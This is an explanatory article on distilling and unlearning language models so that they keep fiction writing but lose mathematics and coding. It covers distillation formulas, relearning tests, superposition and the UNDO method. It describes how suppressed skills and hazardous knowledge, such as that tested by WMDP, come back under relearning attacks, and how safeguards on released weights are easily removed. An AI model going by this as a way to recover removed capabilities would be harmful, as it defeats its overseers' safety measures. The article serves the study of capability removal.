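# Can a language model keep creative writing and lose mathematics and coding? Distillation and the separability of skills

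## What it would mean to keep writing and lose mathematics and coding

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. The same model can usually write a short story, solve a word problem and write a working program, even though nobody built a separate part for each task. Researchers do not yet know whether such a model could lose its ability to do mathematics and write code but still write good fiction. No published study appears to have removed both skills, had the remaining fiction judged, and then tried to retrain the lost skills. Researchers have tested parts of the problem, usually for other purposes, but their results are hard to compare without an agreed definition of success.

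The practical case for such a model rests on cost and safety. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, point out that any single application leaves much of a general model's knowledge unused, so a smaller specialised network might do the same job more cheaply. They add that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities. Their example is a coding assistant, the reverse of the case here, but the point about safety arguably fits a model that writes fiction better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI systems can find software vulnerabilities and write malicious code, and that criminal groups already use them in their operations. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. A skill that is really absent would therefore protect more than a trained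 refusal.

### How a model gets its skills

The network consists of layers of simple calculating units, and each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight or parameter. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, the network outputs a probability for each token that could come next.

Developers begin with random weights (random initialisation), so the network can do nothing useful at first. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the network predicts each token in an immense body of text, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually followed more probable next time. Training on novels, recipes, homework solutions and program code adjusts the same weights.

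Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand short stories. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, especially for mathematics and code, because a computer can check whether the answers are right. A current model has therefore usually had extra training in both skills, and fine-tuning it on fiction starts from weights that already support them.

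### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) proposed the standard form as a way to compress a large model, or a group of models, into a small one that takes less compute to run.

The teacher first processes a piece of text and gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. A formula known as the softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

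p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. It is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. The resulting probabilities are the soft targets. The student processes the same text at the same temperature and produces its own probabilities q, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss:

T² · KL(teacher || student) = T² · Σ_i p_i · log(p_i / q_i)

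KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the teacher's and student's probabilities agree and grows when the student gives too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Hinton and colleagues wrote the loss as a cross-entropy, which differs only by an amount that the student cannot change. A higher temperature shrinks the corrections to the student's weights by a factor of roughly 1/T². Multiplying the loss by T² restores their size, which matters when the student also trains on the correct answers. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

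Suppose a story has reached the words "The old king took off his", and suppose for simplicity that only three words could follow.

| Next word | Teacher's logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| crown | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| coat | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| invoice | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training on this sentence would teach the student only that the next word was "crown". The soft targets also show that "coat" would have been reasonable and "invoice" much less so. A student with logits of 4, 1 and 1 gets the best word right but treats the other two alike. Its loss, including the factor T², is about 0.05 at T = 1 and about 0.15 at T = 2. The mistake among the unlikely words counts for more at the higher temperature, so the student learns more from the smaller probabilities.

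A teacher's probabilities can carry information about things missing from the student's training examples. Hinton and colleagues distilled a network that recognises handwritten digits into a smaller one, leaving every 3 out of the student's training images. The student at first misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of those errors came from a single setting that made the answer "3" too improbable, and correcting it raised the student's accuracy on threes to 98.6%. The student could learn what a 3 looks like because the teacher's probabilities recorded how much other digits resembled one.

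A student distilled only on stories might still learn some of its teacher's mathematics. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, found that soft targets can pass on even randomly generated associations that the teacher had memorised and the student had never seen, though the effect depended strongly on temperature. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), a teacher's preference passed to students through unrelated data, even when the two models did not share starting weights or architecture. These results show that such leakage is possible, but preferences and memorised associations are very different from algebra, so how much mathematics would leak is unknown.

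### Where the student starts

A student model that starts from random weights has no skills, so anything it can do afterwards comes from the distillation. A pretrained student can already do mathematics and write code, and training it to match a teacher's stories changes its weights only as much as matching the stories requires.

The difference may not show in a model's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of student to imitate a model that had never had the unwanted skill, until their outputs matched its outputs almost perfectly. Under further training, the student that had once had the skill regained it much faster than the other.

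Random starts take a lot of compute, however, and most practical distillation avoids them. *KDFP* (2026) describes two common alternatives. One is a copy of the teacher with fewer layers, which needs close to full pretraining to recover from the cuts. The other is a separate small model that is already pretrained. The cut-down copies did very poorly with the training budgets available in that study.

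Distillation methods have also changed since 2015. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. The KL divergence is often reversed, so the loss grows when the student favours tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) separated facts from skill by using random digit tables as the facts and multi-step calculations over those tables as the skill. The students already knew the tables needed for the skill test, and after distillation they solved 79% of calculations with structures new to them, compared with under 1% for a control group. Students taught by a teacher that knew extra tables correctly answered only 13% of simple questions about those tables. Switching back to the forward KL given above restored much of the transfer of facts.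 A multi-step skill therefore seems to pass easily to a student that already knows its components, which is not encouraging for someone who wants a pretrained student to end up without such a skill.

### Three conditions for a successful separation

A model counts as having kept writing and lost mathematics and coding if it writes fiction as well as before, fails at mathematics and coding, and cannot easily regain those skills. Training a model to answer "I can't help with that" whenever a prompt contains an equation leaves its prose intact and reduces its mathematics score to zero, but the model still has the mathematical ability. Scrambling the weights destroys that ability, but it also destroys every other skill, including writing.

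The polite refusal is a case of suppression, in which the skill no longer shows in the model's outputs but a little training brings it back. Removal means the skill is absent, so restoring it takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Removal need not be permanent, since anyone with enough data can teach arithmetic to an untrained network. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks methods from behavioural suppression to true forgetting, and describes true forgetting as an open challenge for large models.

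Researchers call removing a skill or body of knowledge from a model "unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, think the field uses the word too loosely and would reserve it for cases where the changed model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without a specified set of data. One of their examples is a model trained without permission on mathematical solutions written by another model. If its owner must later make it forget them, testing it on the same questions proves little, because it could decline to answer them and still be better at mathematics in general. It is more sensible to test it on new problems and compare it with a model that never had the data.

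Such a comparison model is called an oracle model. The conditions may conflict. If text about mathematics and code helped the original model write well, an oracle trained without that text would write worse, and a model that matched the oracle would fail on the fiction. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and much of the later evidence bears on it.

The usual way to tell suppression from removal is a relearning test. The experimenter starts with a forget set of examples of the unwanted skill and a retain set of examples of the skills to keep. After the attempted removal, the experimenter fine-tunes the model on the forget set and measures how quickly the skill returns, ideally using problems left out of that training. Lee and colleagues ran the fine-tuning for 500 steps at several learning rates (the size of each adjustment), took the fastest recovery, and did the same with the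 oracle. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) used a shorter version, with 100 training examples and measurements at 0, 10, 25, 50 and 100 steps.

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret string was edited out of a small model, and only one to three steps of training on the string brought it back. Any network can memorise a single string quickly, so the result is better evidence about shallow edits than about a broad skill like algebra.

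Slow relearning can also be a sign that a model is badly damaged overall, rather than that it has lost only the targeted skill. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested relearning in a series of altered models, using hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions. Two models that had changed mainly in the targeted areas regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Others regained little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed, so their poor recovery was not a sign of success. A relearning result is therefore meaningful only alongside evidence that the model still writes well.

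### Measuring code and mathematics

Code is the easiest of these skills to score, because a computer can run the answer. HumanEval, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced, contains 164 hand-written problems. Each gives the model the opening line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and then runs the result through about eight tests on average. The score, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every test. If c of n attempts are correct, then for each problem:

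pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The choice of k matters a good deal. The Codex model in that study solved 28.8% of the problems on one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. A claim that a model has lost the ability to code should therefore survive many attempts per problem.

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 entry-level Python tasks with three tests each. The paper classed 58 of 100 randomly chosen tasks as mathematical, such as finding the volume of a sphere. A model that lost only its mathematics would probably lose MBPP points too.

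The common tests for mathematics are GSM8K and MATH. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, a baker makes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, who get six each. MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, covering seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. A program checks the final answer for an exact match.

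Word problems also test language. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to give the final answer without writing out its steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. A model can therefore score low because it has become worse at reading the problem or explaining the steps, even if its arithmetic is intact.

These tests are old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many benchmarks are outdated or contaminated, meaning that their questions have appeared in training data. The tests are also easy, but that matters little here, since a model that has lost mathematics should fail at grade-school level. Contamination is a bigger problem, because a model could answer from memory and appear to have a skill it has lost.

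### Measuring stories

Researchers ask people to judge stories, or have another language model grade them against written criteria, because no program can test whether a story works. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) used the Creative Writing v3 benchmark to check models altered for other reasons. The benchmark gives an overall score and rates fifteen abilities, including pacing, dialogue, believable characters and coherence. Damage to reasoning might show up first in coherence.

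What counts as creative writing is partly a choice. The definition in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) includes fiction, poems, scripts and literary memoir, and excludes reviews, marketing copy and wedding-style speeches. A model could plausibly keep one group and lose the other. Some studies also measure variety. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the share of two-word sequences that are unique and the similarity between a model's different responses. These measures help catch repetition, but a model that produced random words would do very well on both.

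Many experiments on removing skills never have the model write a story. They report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts existing text; a perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), for example, limits damage to a model using its loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and that loss is the logarithm of perplexity. A sharp rise in perplexity shows that the model has been damaged, but a steady value is weak evidence that it can still write fiction, because perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens depend on grammar and local context. Perplexity also doesn't test the model's own writing. A model could predict encyclopedia articles as well as ever and still write stories in which a dead character reappears without explanation.

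In HellaSwag, another frequent stand-in, a model picks the human-written continuation of a short passage from among machine-written ones. The passages come from video descriptions and WikiHow instructions (*HellaSwag*, 2019). Choosing the most likely next step in washing a car tests everyday common sense and requires no writing.

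## Theory and toy networks: why skills share parts

Mathematics and fiction could be hard to separate inside a network for two reasons. Writing a good story might depend on a skill that the network learns from mathematics or code, which would mainly be a problem for someone training a model from scratch on fiction alone. Or the two might be unrelated but happen to be stored in the same weights, which would be a problem for someone trying to cut mathematics out of a trained model. Researchers have studied both possibilities in networks small enough to test thoroughly.

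### Skills that depend on other skills

Michaud and colleagues studied dependence with a puzzle called compositional multitask sparse parity. Each puzzle is a string of zeros and ones. The control bits at the front select a subtask, and each subtask has its own fixed group of positions among the task bits that follow. The answer is the parity of the bits at those positions, which is 1 if an odd number of them are ones and 0 otherwise. If several control bits are on, the answer is the parity of all their groups together. The training data never list the positions, so the network has to find them from examples with correct answers.

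In a small version with two control bits and eight task bits, subtask A might use positions 1, 3 and 4, and subtask B might use positions 2, 5 and 8. Positions 6 and 7 would be distractions.

| Control bits | Task bits | Relevant bits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (A) | 11010010 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 01 (B) | 11010010 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 11 (A and B) | 11010010 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

A network that can already solve A and B can solve the last row by finding the parity of its two answers, 0 and 1, rather than learning a new problem about six bits.

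The main experiment used 64 task bits and four subtasks of four bits each, so the composite task was to compute the parity of 16 bits. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 neurons between the input and output. When the training data contained the four simple subtasks and the composite in equal parts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite within 2 billion examples, and those that succeeded typically needed fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite, none of the 40 networks learned it.

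Parity is so hard to learn directly because finding only some of the positions doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 still does no better than chance, since the missing bit can flip the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks computed the four small parities in the first hidden layer and combined them in the second, so the composite was only about as hard as a parity of four bits. The networks that failed had the same layers and could have represented the same solution. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) makes the general point that a deep network may be able to represent a function built from simpler ones without being able to learn it efficiently.

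The results for shallower networks mostly fit this explanation. With a single hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite from the mixed data, and they took much longer. Widening that layer to match the deeper networks' parameter count did not help (16 of 40). But even the shallow networks, which have no second hidden layer to combine the small parities, did better with the simple subtasks than without them. Some of the benefit of broad training must therefore come from something other than combining the small parities in a second hidden layer.

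If fiction were like the composite task, a model trained only on novels might never learn to plot one, because it would lack simpler skills that are easier to learn from word problems or code. There are good reasons to doubt the effect would be this strong. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and say it is unclear whether real tasks show anything similar. They point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad range of text. Parity is also close to a worst case, since a model that has half learned dialogue can write mediocre dialogue and improve from there.

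The direction of the dependence matters too. A network that computes the composite task from the four simple parities could lose the composite task and keep the parities, but not the reverse. Likewise, if mathematics builds on language, a model can lose mathematics and keep language. Losing mathematics would harm fiction only if fiction depended on mathematics or on something that both need.

Nor does the task alone settle what depends on what. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained networks on a related parity puzzle in which each harder task combines a new parity with the answer to a simpler "parent" task. When the harder tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as their parents, the networks learned the parents first. When they appeared five times as often, the networks learned most of the harder tasks first, which suggests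 that they had found a direct route. According to their theory, the time T needed to learn a skill is roughly

T ∝ κ / p

where p is the share of training examples that need the skill and κ is its difficulty given what the network can already do. Having learned the parent lowers κ, but a large enough p makes up for its absence. By this logic, a model trained almost entirely on fiction might find its own route to whatever fiction requires, even if a general model would have got there through mathematics. The evidence for the switch is thin, however: three random seeds per setting, on a puzzle about bits.

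Real language models do seem to learn simple skills before combinations of them. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models at intervals during pretraining on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. One composite task, turning "run" into "RUNNING", requires both adding "-ing" and capitalising. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than its parts. In the other 22, it reached the required accuracy before at least one part, so it can hardly have depended on doing that part well. The 54 cases are weaker evidence of dependence than they look, because harder tasks would tend to emerge later even if they didn't depend on simpler ones.

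The order was also similar across models. Amber was trained mainly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code, yet their orderings had a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean identical. Multi-step arithmetic was among the last skills to appear, so it cannot have been a prerequisite for the skills that appeared earlier. This is mildly encouraging for keeping basic language skills without mathematics. But the tasks did not include writing a story, and good plotting might well appear later than arithmetic.

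### Skills that share storage

Even unrelated skills can interfere if a network stores them in overlapping ways. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this happens. A feature is some property of the input that a network represents, such as "this is dialogue". A layer's activity is a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature often corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

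A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles, so features can avoid overlapping only if the network represents no more of them than it has dimensions (*Emergent phases of superposition*, 2026). Storing more features than that, with overlapping directions, is called superposition. An active feature then looks like slight activity in others, but this causes little error if most features are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

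A case with three features is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a tiny model has two dimensions and represents fractions (a), dialogue (b) and rain (c), all equally important and equally rare. The best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between each pair:

a = (1, 0)
b = (−1/2, √3/2)
c = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each direction has length 1, and the overlap between any two, measured by their dot product, is −1/2. Now suppose that someone tries to make the model forget fractions by deleting everything that lies along a. For dialogue, this leaves

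b − (b · a)a = (0, √3/2)

which has a squared length of 3/4. Dialogue has lost a quarter of its squared length, and so has rain, even though neither has anything to do with fractions.

The damage can be more than a quarter. Suppose the model detects dialogue by measuring how far the current point lies along b and treats any negative result as zero.

| Features in the text | Dialogue reading before | Dialogue reading after |
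|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 1 | 0.75 |
| Rain | 0 | 0 |
| Dialogue and rain | 0.5 | 0 |

When dialogue and rain are present together, their vectors add to b + c = (−1, 0), which points exactly opposite to a. Deleting the line along a to remove fractions therefore also reduces this sum to zero, so the model can no longer represent dialogue and rain together.

Real models are much wider, so each deletion does much less harm. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known result about packing directions into a space. If ν directions are spread as evenly as possible over m dimensions, the squared overlap between any two is

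(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

For three directions in two dimensions this gives 1/4, as in the example. For a very large number of directions it approaches 1/m. They measured the overlaps in the output layers of four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found that the average squared overlap roughly followed 1/m. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, deleting one direction would then remove only about 0.02% of a typical other feature's squared length. But mathematics is unlikely to be a single feature. Deleting 1,000 independent directions from the same model would remove about a quarter of a typical unrelated feature's squared length, the same share as in the toy example.

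The damage to fiction writing would also depend on which features overlap most. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together tended to overlap, while features that occurred together were at right angles where possible. Algebra and ghost stories rarely appear together, so by this pattern their features would be likely to overlap.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a different arrangement with more realistic data. They trained networks to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Related words clustered together, and their overlap was useful because the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The clusters were clearest when the network had to compress heavily or when training penalised large weights. If language models store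 features this way, deleting mathematics would mostly damage related skills, perhaps counting and measurement, and would leave the ability to write a ghost story fairly intact. This arrangement seems more plausible for real text, but the evidence comes from a network that only reconstructs lists of words. Elhage and colleagues also thought it very unclear how much of their own results would carry over to real networks.

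### Cutting one skill out of a toy network

Michaud and colleagues also tested whether they could remove one skill from a network and keep another. They trained networks on two families of parity tasks, which they call skill trees. Each tree had three simple three-bit subtasks and a composite of all three. The trees used different bits, and no task in one was a component of any task in the other, so the tasks did not require the network to mix the two trees.

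The aim was to keep the composite task of one tree and lose that of the other. The researchers measured how much removing each neuron changed the loss on the wanted task. They then pruned the network (set chosen weights or neurons to zero), starting with the neurons whose removal changed the loss least. Accuracy on the wanted task usually fell quickly. To see whether the mechanism for that task had survived, they trained the pruned network for another 1,000 steps, too few to learn a composite task from nothing. The same training on the unwanted task amounts to a short relearning test.

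The results varied widely with the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. In some networks, the researchers could prune until only the wanted task was recoverable. In others, they pruned as much as they could while still being able to restore 98% accuracy on the wanted task, but some of the unwanted task came back too. Some neurons mattered to both trees. So two networks with the same design and training data can differ by chance in how separable their skills are.

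A change in training solved the problem. Before pruning, the researchers trained the network for 10,000 more steps on the wanted task alone and added a penalty to the loss, known as the group lasso:

λ · Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θ_i²)

Each group g contains the weights θ attached to one neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (0.001 here). A neuron adds to the penalty unless all its weights are zero, so the only neurons that survive are those that help with the wanted task enough to offset their penalty. Afterwards the researchers could prune more heavily without losing the wanted task, and they could not recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

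So shared storage need not be permanent, at least in a small network. The relearning test was fairly weak, though, because it used composite examples, from which networks learn most slowly. Someone with examples of the simple subtasks might have rebuilt the lost skill sooner. One parity task is also much easier to specify than fiction. The penalty removes whatever the model does not need for the training examples, so training on a narrow collection of stories could considerably reduce its range as a writer. Skills may also be harder to separate in large models. When Michaud and colleagues pruned a language model to specialise it in Python, removing random parts worked about as well as removing carefully chosen ones, once further training had repaired the damage.

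### Many circuits or one general algorithm

Michaud and colleagues end with two possibilities for what a general model might be. It might be a large collection of task-specific circuits, each a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. Or its abilities might come mostly from a single general algorithm that it applies to everything.

If a language model is a collection of circuits, someone could keep those needed for fiction and discard the rest. The resulting model would be smaller and would write just as well, except perhaps when a story required arithmetic. Its mathematical ability would be gone, not just suppressed. If the model instead uses one general algorithm, the process that keeps a murder mystery consistent also solves equations. A model that still wrote excellent mysteries would then have most of what it needed for mathematics and should relearn it quickly, while a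 model that truly could not do mathematics should write worse. The two theories differ most in what they predict for long, intricate plots, whereas a model might manage a short poem under either.

Studies of arithmetic give the circuit picture some support. Earlier work had found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as answers within a certain range. Removing them ruins arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively intact. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for such neurons in three Llama models, using the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code. They found that the models used a small set of these neurons for all three formats. When a model got an addition or subtraction right in one format and wrong in another, copying the activity of these neurons from the successful run to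 the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors.

This helps someone who wants to remove mathematics and coding together, because a single removal could damage both. But these were single operations with short answers. The abilities to set up a word problem or structure a program seem more likely to overlap with the skills of a novelist.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found evidence both that tasks share parts and that they use separate ones, depending on how finely the model was divided. They studied five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They first treated whole blocks of neurons and attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) as single units. At this level, removing the circuit for one task hurt other tasks about as much as removing their own circuits did, with a difference in accuracy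 of 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method used to find the circuits. At the level of individual neurons, removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another's. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example.

Cutting out large parts of a model to remove its mathematics would probably damage its writing, but most of the neurons involved in any given problem would remain if only those that reliably serve mathematics were cut. The methods for finding circuits are also far from settled. At the coarser level, the circuits that Li and Subramani's two methods found for the same task had less in common than the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that circuits which look different can do the same job, so a difference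 in structure alone does not show that two skills are separate.

Neurons and attention heads may be the wrong units for separating skills. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into many simple pieces that add up to the original. They trained the split so that each input needs only a few pieces, and removing any combination of the others should barely affect the output. A weight matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that the network stores in superposition. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads. As a demonstration, the researchers rewrote by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

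*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version that needs less compute and finds only the pieces used on a chosen set of data, which is closer to what removing mathematics would require. If mathematics can be separated into such pieces, someone could remove it from a model even if it shares every neuron with fiction. However, the model that Bushnaq and colleagues split had only four layers and 67 million parameters, and a model of that size has very little mathematics to remove.

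## Distillation experiments

To cut mathematics out of a trained model, a developer must first locate it within the model. Distillation avoids this step, because the developer can instead train a second model on the first model's outputs and try to pass on only the wanted skills. Lee and colleagues ran the most relevant experiments, though they did not test fiction. In one experiment they kept English and removed Korean, and in another they kept addition and subtraction and removed multiplication and division.

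### Why matching outputs is not enough

The models in the language experiment were small, with about 100 million parameters. The original model trained on a billion tokens of English web pages and a billion of Korean, and the oracle trained on the English alone. The models in the arithmetic experiment had about 300 million parameters and trained on English text mixed with generated problems, written as equations or short word problems. The original's problems covered all four operations, and the oracle's covered only addition and subtraction.

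Lee and colleagues then distilled each oracle into two kinds of student, one starting as the original model and the other from random weights. The training data included the unwanted material, so the students had to copy the oracle's failures as well as its successes.

Both matched the oracle almost perfectly, but the first regained the lost skill quickly, while the second relearned it about as slowly as the oracle did. The Korean test used only about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text in the original model's pretraining.

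Many different sets of weights can produce the same outputs, and training stops changing the weights once the outputs match. The original model probably needs only a shallow change to start producing bad Korean, so the parts that process Korean can remain. A randomly initialised student has no such parts, and copying an oracle that cannot predict Korean provides no training signal to develop them.

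Ordinary unlearning has the same weakness. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* cites a 2024 evaluation in which relearning recovered more than 88% of the supposedly removed knowledge. It also notes that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning. A publisher that fine-tuned a model on its own novels after unlearning might therefore restore some of the mathematics.

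### Suppressing a skill before distilling

In practice a developer has no oracle to copy, and a developer who had one would not need distillation. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle with a version of the original model that had been through a round of unlearning. They tried three unlearning methods, each of which minimises the sum of a term for the forget set and a term for the retain set.

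| Method | Effect on the forget set | Effect on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference (GradDiff) | Makes the correct next token less probable | Makes the correct next token more probable |
| Maximizing Entropy (MaxEnt) | Pushes the probabilities of all tokens towards equality | Makes the correct next token more probable |
| Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) | Pushes the activity of chosen layers in a random direction | Keeps that activity close to the original model's |

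GradDiff, for example, minimises

L = −L_forget + L_retain

where each term on the right is the usual prediction loss. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set.

The methods damaged the model in different ways. The original model had a loss of 3.47 on Korean and 4.94 on English. MaxEnt raised the Korean loss to 12.4 and the English loss only to 4.99. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.45, so MaxEnt reduced the model's predictions of Korean almost to chance. GradDiff raised the Korean loss to 35, far worse than chance. A model can reach that loss by recognising Korean and giving Korean words almost no probability, so a very high loss does not prove that the model has lost its knowledge of Korean. RMU did more damage to English, raising the loss to 5.46 even at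 the lowest learning rate.

The original arithmetic model correctly answered 87.5% of addition and subtraction problems and 86.8% of multiplication and division problems. These figures fell to 80% and 1.3% after MaxEnt, and to 62% and 6.8% after RMU. GradDiff could do about as well as MaxEnt but was extremely sensitive to its settings. Raising the learning rate from 7 to 8 millionths cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 83% to 1.5%, and on addition and subtraction from 91% to 82%. At 20 millionths, accuracy on addition and subtraction fell to 18%.

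Lee and colleagues then distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialised student of the same size, using the original mixture of training data. The student still processed Korean text, but it was trained to match the teacher's probabilities, which were now useless for Korean. This meant the researchers didn't have to sort the whole training set. The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

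This works only if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities alone. Developers often add a second loss that trains the student to predict the actual next token in the text. If the text contained algebra, that loss would teach the student algebra no matter how bad the teacher was at it.

The distilled students relearned much more slowly than their suppressed teachers, and some were nearly as slow as the oracle. RMU gave the weakest result in arithmetic, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its poor balance in the teacher between suppressing multiplication and preserving addition. A student can inherit both the multiplication ability that unlearning failed to suppress and the damage it did to addition. If unlearning mathematics made the teacher's stories worse, the student's stories would probably be worse too.

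English and Korean are easy to tell apart because they use different scripts and mostly different tokens. The arithmetic result is therefore a better guide to whether mathematics can be separated from fiction. A word problem about sharing marbles looks much like one about collecting them, yet the model kept most of one skill while losing the other. But the multiplication problems used only numbers from 1 to 20, and a network could memorise all 400 possible pairs. The model may have lost a times table rather than a general method, so the result is weak evidence about a model that can work through a long proof.

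### UNDO: starting from a damaged copy

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining it. Lee and colleagues looked for something cheaper and proposed Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), which has three steps:

1. Suppress the unwanted skill with an ordinary unlearning method. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage every weight in the copy. The result is the student.
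3. Distil the teacher into the student until the student has recovered the wanted skills.

The damage follows the formula

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_teacher + αβN

Here θ stands for the weights and N for random numbers of the kind used to initialise a new network. The mixing coefficient α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (the teacher's weights are completely removed), and β sets the size of the noise. If α and β are both 1, the student is an ordinary randomly initialised network.

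In many of the experiments α was 0.6 and β was 0.1. Suppose one of the teacher's weights is 0.50 and the random number drawn for it is −0.20. The student's weight is then

0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.20) = 0.188

Most of the change comes from shrinking the weight, and the noise contributes only −0.012. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding, from varying both settings, that α had a large effect on relearning and β had a much smaller one.

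Distillation stopped once the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted skills, or after one pass through the pretraining data. More damage (a higher α) made the removed skill harder to relearn but took longer to repair. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to the compute used, and even an α of 0.2 made a visible difference. For arithmetic, α had little benefit until it reached about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute that retraining took.

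Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO with two methods designed to make unlearning last. Sharpness-Aware Minimization favors weights that can be disturbed without changing the model's outputs much, and Representation Noising adds noise to the model's internal representations of the unwanted material. Both lost much of their effect after 500 steps of relearning, while UNDO lost much less.

The results were less impressive on a released model, Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues tried to remove the knowledge tested by the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They used an α of 0.25 with no noise, then tried to restore the knowledge in seven ways, varying the data, the text length and whether they disturbed the weights first. UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects, after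 both MaxEnt and RMU. But the model scored an average of 4.88% lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and other methods offered a similar balance between forgetting and general performance.

Heavier damage left the model much worse than the original, even after distillation. The original scored 55% on the MMLU questions. With an α of 0.35, the damaged copy recovered to only 37% after distillation, and with an α of 0.6 it reached 25%, the score expected from guessing on questions with four options.

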